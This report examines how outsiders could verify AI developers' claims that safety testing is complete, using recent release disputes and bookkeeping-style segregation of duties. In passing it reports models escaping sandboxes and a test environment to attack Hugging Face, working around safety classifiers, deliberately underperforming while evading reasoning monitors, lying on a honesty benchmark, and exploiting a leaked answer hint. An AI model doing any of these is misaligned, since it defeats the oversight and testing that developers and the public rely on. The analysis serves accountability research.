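# Independent verification of AI developers' claims that safety testing is complete before release

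## How AI models are tested before release and who vouches for the tests

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, it tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and it publishes a report on the tests and their results. Governments, customers and the public rely on this report because hardly anyone outside the company has used the model and there is little other evidence about it. But the company that declares the testing finished usually ran the tests itself, kept the records and will earn money from the release. If it left out a slow test or copied a result wrongly, nobody else may be able to tell. Independent verification gives someone outside the company enough access to catch such omissions and errors.

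A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it. An attestation is a statement that someone has done specified work or that a specified condition holds, made by a party that is accountable for the statement. "Safety testing is complete" is an attestation that combines separate claims about the tests, the version of the model and the findings. A verifier is a person or body, inside or outside the developer, that checks an attestation it did not make against evidence. This check is called verification.

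### From finished training to launch

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser safeguards. Anthropic released successors to both in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Much of what outsiders know about the testing of the September model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a type of report that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and their results.

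Anthropic starts testing a model before training ends. It saves copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and evaluates several of them before making its final assessment of the release candidate's risk. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

Before testing begins, a developer should fix a test plan that lists the evaluations, their methods and their pass conditions. To choose the evaluations, its staff work from its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what results it requires before release. One such framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes four thresholds that call for stronger protection: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and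 the automation of research. Anthropic does not commit itself to particular tests, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Outsiders learn the tests and pass marks mainly from system cards, after the results are in. The list of tests also changes from model to model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two of its three tests of biological design and added three others that it considered more informative. The change may well be an improvement, but to check whether OpenAI ran every test it had planned, a reader needs the plan as it stood before testing.

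Capability evaluations measure what the model can do. Anthropic's staff ran most of them for Mythos 5.1, some with material from outside partners. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the model has to produce DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. Automated tests like these can log the prompts, answers, scores and settings of every run, while the card gives summary scores.

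For several of these tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about the model's knowledge. To test the safeguards themselves, staff and outside testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The resulting record of attempts and responses means little unless the testers also note which protections were switched on. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the configuration with the stricter safeguards. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and notes that the result covers only one layer of its defences.

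In red teaming, which overlaps with both kinds of test, people try to make the model misbehave or produce something dangerous. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Someone at the developer must then interpret the transcripts and ratings, including disagreements like this one.

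Outside testers report incidents as well as scores. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity and published that rating.

The developer's own employees may be using the model by this point, which produces more evidence. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that the model worked around safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI now requires its Astra models to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff may use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with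 public release as the last stage.

People inside the company then weigh the results in an internal safety review. Anthropic divides this review between two documents. It publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, and each new model's system card explains how that model changes the report's assessment. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, in-house specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance, receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

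OpenAI divides the work differently. Its *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommend safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversee the decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

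The release decision is a separate step, though the same people may make it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments, so the relevant records are that officer's approval and the assessment behind it. The developer publishes the system card alongside the model. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long.

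Developers sometimes correct test results after publishing them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It noted the change in the card, but anyone who used the scores in the nearly three weeks before the correction had incorrect figures.

### What the developer states and who stands behind it

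Near the front of the September card, Anthropic states, "Unless otherwise specified, evaluations in this system card are from the final snapshots." It also says that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and engaged external evaluators, whose input "contributes to" its risk determinations and its decision to launch. Together, these statements amount to an attestation by the company. The title page lists Anthropic and no individual, and the card uses "we" throughout.

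Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". That clause applies to Risk Reports, and another part of the policy gives the officer the power to approve deployments. Outside testers have neither power at Anthropic or at OpenAI. OpenAI itself determined that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which the company requires safeguards even during development.

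How far readers can rely on such statements depends on details that are easy to miss. In its summary of findings on catastrophic risk, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several chemical and biological scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. There is a sensible reason for using the earlier one, as explained above, and "this section" may cover less than it seems to. But confirming which snapshot produced which score would require the run logs, which Anthropic holds.

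### Testing the model and checking the claim

An evaluator tests the model, while a verifier checks the claim about the tests. Outside bodies do both kinds of work for developers. An outside body named in a system card has usually done something narrower than check the whole document, though readers who see a respected name may assume it checked everything.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four evaluations relevant to how easily people could monitor Astra, and concluded that the model has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring works overall. Its findings are useful evidence about Astra, but they don't show whether OpenAI ran its own biology tests as it reported.

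A verifier checking whether a developer completed its safety testing would ask for the test plan, the run logs, proof of which model version produced them, and a list of the problems testers found and what the developer did about each. It could do this without querying the model. It could also confirm the developer's entire account and still might not know whether the tests were any good, unless its brief included judging them.

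*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) somewhat blurs the line between confirming claims and adding evidence to them, because it defines third-party assessments as evaluations that do either. One arrangement it describes comes close to verification. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Few organisations outside the large laboratories can run experiments on that scale, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Over several weeks, they examined outputs from the tests and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of these and published its reasons for declining the rest. By OpenAI's description, the assessors checked its methods and reasoning using material it supplied, and did less to check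 that the material was complete.

Anthropic has committed to having an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that the same auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate the systems and practices themselves against relevant standards, with access to non-public information for both. Combining the two jobs is useful because someone who has run similar tests is better placed to spot an unusual log. The auditors still need to state the two conclusions separately, since either can be true without the other.

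### Why public documents are not enough

Readers cannot verify the testing themselves, because run logs, intermediate snapshots and many results stay inside the company. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a full transcript of a biological red-teaming exercise could help the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for cutting material from the public version of a Risk Report. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain confidential, but they complain that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

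Longer documents help only up to a point. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the system card for those earlier models with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on in-house testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It adds that similar practices are common across the industry.

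Companies also word the commitments in their safety frameworks so loosely that an outsider often cannot tell whether they have kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). This matters more now that laws in California and the European Union refer to these frameworks. The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The highest was Anthropic's, at 34%, but that score is out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

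When lapses in testing become public, it is often because the developer chose to report them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It may well have been right, but the public had no independent assessment to confirm this.

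## What "testing is complete" can mean

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI answered that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process", as Fortune (2026) reported. But the critics were complaining about safeguards, and OpenAI could have run every test it planned and still have left out a safeguard that the results called for. A statement that testing is complete combines at least seven claims, and any one of them can be false while the other six are true:

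1. Coverage: the test plan included every risk in the developer's safety framework.
2. Execution: staff or outside testers ran every test in the plan.
3. Version: they ran the tests on the version that users receive.
4. Method: they followed the stated method and tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.
5. Reporting: the developer reported the results accurately and in full.
6. Resolution: the developer resolved every serious finding.
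7. Timing: all of this happened before the developer decided to release the model.

### How each claim can fail on its own

Suppose a developer's framework lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of the public, and loss of human control over the model. Its plan contains 40 tests, none of them about manipulation. Staff run all 40 on the right version, report the results faithfully, and fix what they find before release. The coverage claim is false, though the other six claims hold. Readers of the system card would probably not notice, because 40 sets of results look thorough. The coverage claim also excludes risks missing from the framework itself. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

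Suppose the plan covers all four risks, but one test is a two-month laboratory study with novices. The developer launches without it and admits this in the system card. Execution has failed, though the reporting is honest. The UK AI Security Institute's unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI disclosed in its system card, may be a real example. They count as a failure of execution only if OpenAI's plan included them, and the plan is not public. A developer can sometimes make up for missing evidence by assuming the worst. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

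The version claim fails if staff test a snapshot from early August and the company then trains the model for two more weeks before release. Gallagher describes a dispute of this kind over Google's Gemini 3 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep such commitments. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the model's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on the new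 model all along.

That is an inference, and Google's additional evaluations may have covered the right model. A record of which model produced each result would show whether they did. The claim should allow exceptions, such as tests on helpful-only versions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran some of these tests on Astra for OpenAI.

The method claim would be false if the plan allowed the model ten attempts at each task, with web access, but staff who were short of time allowed only one attempt, without it. Even if they reported the scores correctly, the model would look weaker than it is. The rule for counting answers can matter just as much. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge involved in making a biological threat, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% if refusals count as wrong and 90.00% if they count as right. OpenAI published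 both figures and relied on the higher, more cautious one. A developer that picked the rule after seeing the scores could have put the model on either side of the threshold.

It is more difficult to establish whether a model was tested hard enough. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. A verifier can therefore confirm how many attempts the testers made and what tools the model had, but not that the results show the model's full capability.

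Reporting fails if a developer runs a jailbreak test three times and publishes only the best score. Later edits can also make it fail. OpenAI's card for Astra has a change log, which is good practice. In an entry dated 9 September, OpenAI says that, "to reduce confusion", it removed a chart from the section on how the model reasons about being graded. Readers need the earlier version of the card to judge whether the removal mattered. Some transcripts have to stay confidential, so reporting "in full" can only mean that the verifier sees everything and the public version marks what is missing.

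xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a fairly clean example of a dispute about resolution. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent.

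The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about what counts as resolved. It was the first model OpenAI placed in the "High" category for cybersecurity, and critics read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said the rule applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", though two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought it was clear. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for that kind of independence. Calling an issue "resolved" therefore tells readers little unless the developer names the rule it applied and the person who applied it.

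Finally, a company might approve a release on Friday, receive its last test results the following Wednesday, and launch the week after. Even if the results are good and only the timing claim is false, this is a serious failure because those tests played no part in the decision. For Astra, OpenAI writes that an internal report on safeguards informed its advisory group's recommendation and its leaders' decision to launch. That is the right order, and a verifier would want to see the dates to confirm it.

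### Completion, adequacy and safety

Completion means the developer did the work it promised. Adequacy means it was the right work. Safety means the remaining risks are acceptable. The seven claims are mostly about completion, although "hard enough" and "resolved" involve some judgement about adequacy.

A developer can finish its tests and find that the model is not ready. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI presented this as its own choice. A claim that testing was complete could have been true of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would not have been a reason to release the model.

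Testing can also be complete but inadequate. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI has retired, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The instructions did not include the number of correct candidates, but some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable whose name included "single_true". A verifier could have confirmed that every run of this test was completed without discovering the flaw.

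*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) gives readers of system cards a way to score how well a document supports a claim on eight criteria, and to rate separately their confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. The two ratings can differ because a well-organised document can rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen, and neither rating measures whether the model is safe.

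The seven claims also leave out whether the testing itself endangered anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such experiments. All seven claims could be true of a model even after an incident like this.

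Gallagher argues that auditing proves little if the standards are weak, which would limit the value of checking completion alone. The example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, in order to satisfy that law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. A certificate saying so would be accurate, but the public might well read more into it.

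Checking completion could make plans worse, because a company that expects someone to check its promises has a reason to promise less or use vaguer terms. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions, including pauses in development. A company can also openly drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

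The main argument for checking completion is that people can check whether testing is complete before they agree on what is safe. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for each of its three new tests of biological design, and it chose provisional ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the threshold is 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. Another panel might have chosen 0.45 or 0.80. OpenAI's records could not show which threshold is right, but they could show whether staff ran the test on all three datasets and whether the score was 0.40. Gallagher quotes a similar point from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

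Judging whether testing was adequate also depends on knowing whether it was completed. A biologist who finds a test plan excellent learns little about the model if staff ran only half the tests. When a verifier confirms that a company carried out a weak plan exactly, critics can focus on the plan, because the company can no longer suggest that it did more in private.

On balance, a check confined to completion is worth having if the developer publishes the plan, or at least shows it to someone qualified to criticise it, and the verifier says plainly that it has not judged whether the tests were the right ones or whether the model is safe. Without those conditions, Gallagher's objection seems right to me, because a certificate of any kind would give a weak plan credibility it had not earned.

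### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint against OpenAI, in September 2026, is a harder case. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that companies choose the rules themselves and then have to "follow through".

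These rules are in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework is separate from the older Preparedness Framework. It lists four risk categories and describes three tiers of increasing capability. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section on any of the four categories.

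OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It also said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the governance framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. The reply does not explain why the tiers were missing, and Forlini writes that the reason is unclear.

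The two frameworks overlap a good deal, so the size of the gap depends on the category.

| Risk category | Tiers in the governance framework | Closest rating in the Astra system card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | "Critical", with a definition almost identical to Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | "High" for biology and chemistry, with a definition close to Tier 2 |
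| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Below "High" for AI self-improvement, which is only part of the category |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |

For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, mostly just the label is missing, since a reader with both documents can work out the likely tier. The allegation is weak on harmful manipulation. OpenAI writes in the governance framework that its approach there is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Preparedness Framework does not help either. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the April 2025 update.

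A tier would have been informative for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if its work is broadly equal to an expert's on complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI's own tests of Astra give mixed evidence on the second condition. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a coding test and avoid detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1% of the cases. In another test, the model attacked a planted target on instruction, and a monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. Whether these results put Astra in Tier 2 is a matter of judgment, and readers of the card cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI made that judgment.

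OpenAI's text is unclear about whether it promised to make that decision and publish it. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it wide discretion. But it also writes that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It says that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but does not expressly promise to publish the tier. In a document on the contents of such frameworks, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise has developers compare their results with risk tiers as a step towards the release decision.

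The allegation concerns two of the seven claims, coverage and reporting. If OpenAI never assessed Astra for loss of control as a category, its plan did not cover every risk in its framework. If it made the assessment but kept the result in its internal record, the coverage claim is true and the dispute is about what it had to publish. The allegation does not concern which version OpenAI tested or when it finished. A verifier with access to the internal record could probably establish within a day whether OpenAI made the assessment, though the question of whether it broke the law might take much longer to resolve.

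### Late and shortened testing in 2024 and 2025

Earlier disputes were mostly about time. Developers have since replaced the models involved and changed their practices, but the disputes show how differently people can use the word "complete".

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch that May. Employees said they had felt pressure to meet the date and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that the company was rethinking how it did this work. OpenAI may well have run every planned test before the launch, but a week may be too short to find out what a model can do, and it is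 unclear whether a bad result could still have moved the date.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run a round of evaluations late and had used weak prompting. The deadline was part of a schedule of periodic checks, so missing it was less serious than testing late before a launch. Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. This was a reasonable response to rushed work, but it also allowed more time to pass between checks.

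Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish documentation when it made the model generally available. It later added a fuller account of the testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a public commitment to transparency, and Google said it was keeping its commitments. If Google's account is right, it ran the tests on time and only the report was late. For those three weeks, however, the public could use the model but had no published results to check that account against.

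In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. It also reported criticism that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier snapshots instead of the version it released. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the snapshots were essentially the same as the final models. Both answers are plausible. Automation can reduce a week of human work to an hour, but it helps less when an expert needs time to try unusual approaches. The number of days by itself is weak evidence of whether testing was complete. The plan would need to state how much work each test requires, so that a verifier could compare it with the work testers did.

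### A statement precise enough to check

Most of these disputes arose because a company used a general word where it could have given a date, a version number or the name of a rule. Samadi offers a useful test for a checkable claim, which is that a reader should be able to identify its subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the threshold, the evidence and the decision that follows from it.

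The attestation below applies this to the seven claims for an imaginary developer, Example AI. Its first line identifies the model and the person responsible for the statement, and each of the other lines makes one claim. The attestation allows exceptions, because real testing always has some, but the developer must list them. It does not state that the model is safe or that the plan was good.

1. This statement concerns Example-4, build 4.0.17, with safeguard configuration C-9, which users will receive on 12 March. Example AI's head of safety signs it and answers for its accuracy.
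2. Test plan P-3, which Example AI fixed on 10 January and attaches here, contains at least one test and a pass condition for each of the four risks in its safety framework, version 2.1.
3. Staff and outside testers ran all 40 tests in plan P-3 to the end. Annex A lists every change to the plan since 10 January, with its date, its reason and the person who approved it.
4. They ran 34 of the tests on build 4.0.17 with configuration C-9. Annex B names the build and configuration for each of the other six and explains the choice.
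5. Every test met the plan's minimum for attempts, tools, time and computing budget, and followed its rule for counting refusals. Annex C lists all departures.
6. The system card gives the result of every test, including failed and repeated runs, and marks each place where Example AI has withheld details. The verifier has the complete results.
7. Annex D lists every finding that a tester rated as serious. For each, it gives either the fix and the result of the retest, or the rule that allowed Example AI to accept the risk and the name of the person who accepted it.
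8. Example AI finished all the work in lines 2 to 7 on 4 March. Its chief executive approved the release on 6 March, with this statement and its annexes in hand.

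## Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both make an error or false record and conceal it. At Example AI, the imaginary developer, the head of safety signs the attestation and the chief executive approves the release. If one person did both, they could sign a false statement and approve the release before anyone else had checked it. Bookkeepers have long used segregation of duties to guard against theft, and their version is the easiest to follow.

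### The bookkeeper's version

Accountants divide the handling of money into four duties. One person authorises a payment, another holds the money, another records the transaction, and a fourth reconciles the records with the bank statement by comparing the two and explaining any difference.

Suppose a small firm lets its bookkeeper, Ruth, approve invoices, pay them, record the payments and check the ledger against the bank statement. She invents a cleaning company, approves its invoice for £4,800, pays the money into her own account and records it under "cleaning". When she compares the ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month, they match, so nobody else has a reason to look.

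The firm then divides the work. Omar approves invoices, Lena makes the payments, Ruth keeps the ledger, and Tom reconciles it with the bank statement. If Lena pays herself £4,800, Tom finds a payment with no ledger entry, so Lena needs Ruth to write a false one. Ruth can still write false entries, but she can't move money without Lena. Even if Lena and Ruth collude, Tom may ask to see an invoice that Omar approved.

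Omar could still cheat alone. If he approved an invoice from a cleaning company he had invented, Lena, Ruth and Tom would all process it in good faith. The firm can close this gap by having someone other than Omar confirm, before Lena pays, that the cleaners came. AI releases have the same weakness, because an executive can approve one in good faith based on reports of tests that nobody ran.

Segregation of duties makes fraud much harder because a thief needs an accomplice. If one employee in a hundred would steal given the chance, the chance that two chosen at random both would is about one in ten thousand. The real chance is higher, because colleagues share friends, bosses and grievances. But a thief also has to approach a colleague, who may report it. Dividing the work also catches honest mistakes. If one employee types £48,000 instead of £4,800, the other can catch the error.

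### Two keys and nine rules

Computer scientists later turned the idea into design rules. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight principles for preventing unauthorised use of data. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. If different people or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). In 2024, Anthropic planned a similar rule for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees would have to justify each request for access and get approval, and the access would be temporary.

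The power to change permissions can undo segregation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user, O'Hara, can access a file. Even if O'Hara has no access now, he may be able to change the list of people who do, or change who may edit that list. Similarly, a tester who cannot edit the test logs but can grant himself permission to edit them still controls the records.

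David Clark and David Wilson gave a fuller version in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error in their data. In their model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, such as one that records a delivery, and each program must leave the data in a valid state. People check the five certification rules (C1 to C5), and the computer applies the four enforcement rules (E1 to E4). The right-hand column applies each rule to safety testing.

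| Rule | What Clark and Wilson require | Equivalent in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Checking procedures detect invalid data | A check of the records finds missing or inconsistent runs |
| C2 | Each approved program keeps valid data valid | The scoring software calculates and stores scores correctly |
| C3 | The list of who may run what separates duties | Nobody who runs tests can edit the logs |
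| C4 | Every program writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did | Every run, including a failed one, leaves an entry that nobody can delete |
| C5 | Programs turn outside data into valid data or reject it | Outside testers' results pass a check before they enter the records |
| E1 | Only approved programs can change the data | Staff cannot type in a score by hand |
| E2 | Users can run only the programs listed for them, on the data listed | A biology tester cannot rescore a cybersecurity test |
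| E3 | The system confirms each user's identity | Every run carries one person's name, with no shared accounts |
| E4 | Only the person who certifies a program can change who may run it, and that person may not run it | Whoever grants permissions runs no tests |

C3 and E4 are the rules that separate duties, but they depend on the others. Without C4, for example, a verifier could confirm today's permissions and still not know who changed a score last week.

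Clark and Wilson's rules may be stricter than necessary. Nash and Poland describe a commercial product, widely used for financial transactions, that separated duties sensibly but did not satisfy them. They also discuss dynamic separation of duty, under which an employee may be qualified for two roles but may not perform both on the same transaction.

Auditors use a looser framework, *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations, published in 1992 and revised in 2013. Its five components are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Segregation of duties is one of the control activities, the policies and procedures that managers use to reduce risks. Under the 2013 version, managers separate incompatible duties or, where that is impractical, choose another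 control. COSO's chairman, Rittenberg (2005), told a committee advising the US Securities and Exchange Commission that one element without the others "is not internal control". For a developer, even a well-drawn list of duties therefore does little to reduce risk if nobody checks whether staff follow it.

### Second signatures, peer review and rotation

Companies often have other checks that look like segregation, such as a second signature, where two people approve the same step. If Omar's deputy also signs the fake cleaning invoice, but knows only what Omar has told her, her signature adds no evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys are closer to a second signature than to the bookkeepers' division of duties, since both keyholders take part in the same act, and the second key helps only if its holder decides independently.

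In peer review, a colleague reads the work and comments on it, which is a good way to find a badly chosen test or a weak conclusion. But the reviewer usually works from a file that the author put together, and often can't make the author address the comments. The internal criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports is peer review in this sense.

Rotation moves a whole job from one person to another. Ruth's successor might well discover the fake cleaning company, but only after the money had gone. Rotation is also a useful deterrent, because Ruth would know that a successor could find the fraud. It may be too slow for an AI release, since the developer could launch the model long before the next person takes over the logs.

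### Six duties in a release

A release involves at least six duties: setting the test plan, running the tests, keeping the records, judging the results, signing the attestation and approving the release. Suppose a tester at Example AI finds that the safeguards fail on 9 of 200 jailbreak prompts. He runs the test again with easier prompts, and the safeguards fail on 2. If he also keeps the logs, he can delete the first run, and readers of the system card won't know about it. If the infrastructure team keeps the logs and he can't edit them, he needs someone on that team to help him delete the run.

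The grid below shows one way to divide the duties. "Never" marks a pair of duties that would let one person hide a false account of the testing, or would remove an important check on the decision to launch. "With care" means one person can hold both duties if the records keeper has a dated copy of the plan and its pass marks before testing begins.

| | Run tests | Keep records | Judge results | Sign attestation | Approve release |
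|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set plan** | With care | Never | With care | With care | Never |
| **Run tests** | | Never | Never | With care | Never |
| **Keep records** | | | Never | Never | Never |
| **Judge results** | | | | Allowed | Never |
| **Sign attestation** | | | | | Never |

Each forbidden pair allows a particular abuse:

- Plan and records: rewriting the plan to fit the results, then backdating it.
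- Plan and release: leaving out a test because it might delay the launch.
- Tests and records: deleting a failed run, or logging one that never happened.
- Tests and judgment: accepting the results of a test that the same person botched.
- Tests and release: cutting a slow test short to meet the launch date.
- Records and judgment: removing a transcript that contradicts the verdict.
- Records and attestation: changing the logs to match a statement already signed.
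- Records and release: deleting a warning after an incident and denying having seen it.
- Judgment and release: calling a bad result acceptable in order to launch, with no other opinion on file.
- Attestation and release: relying on one's own signature as proof that the work is done.

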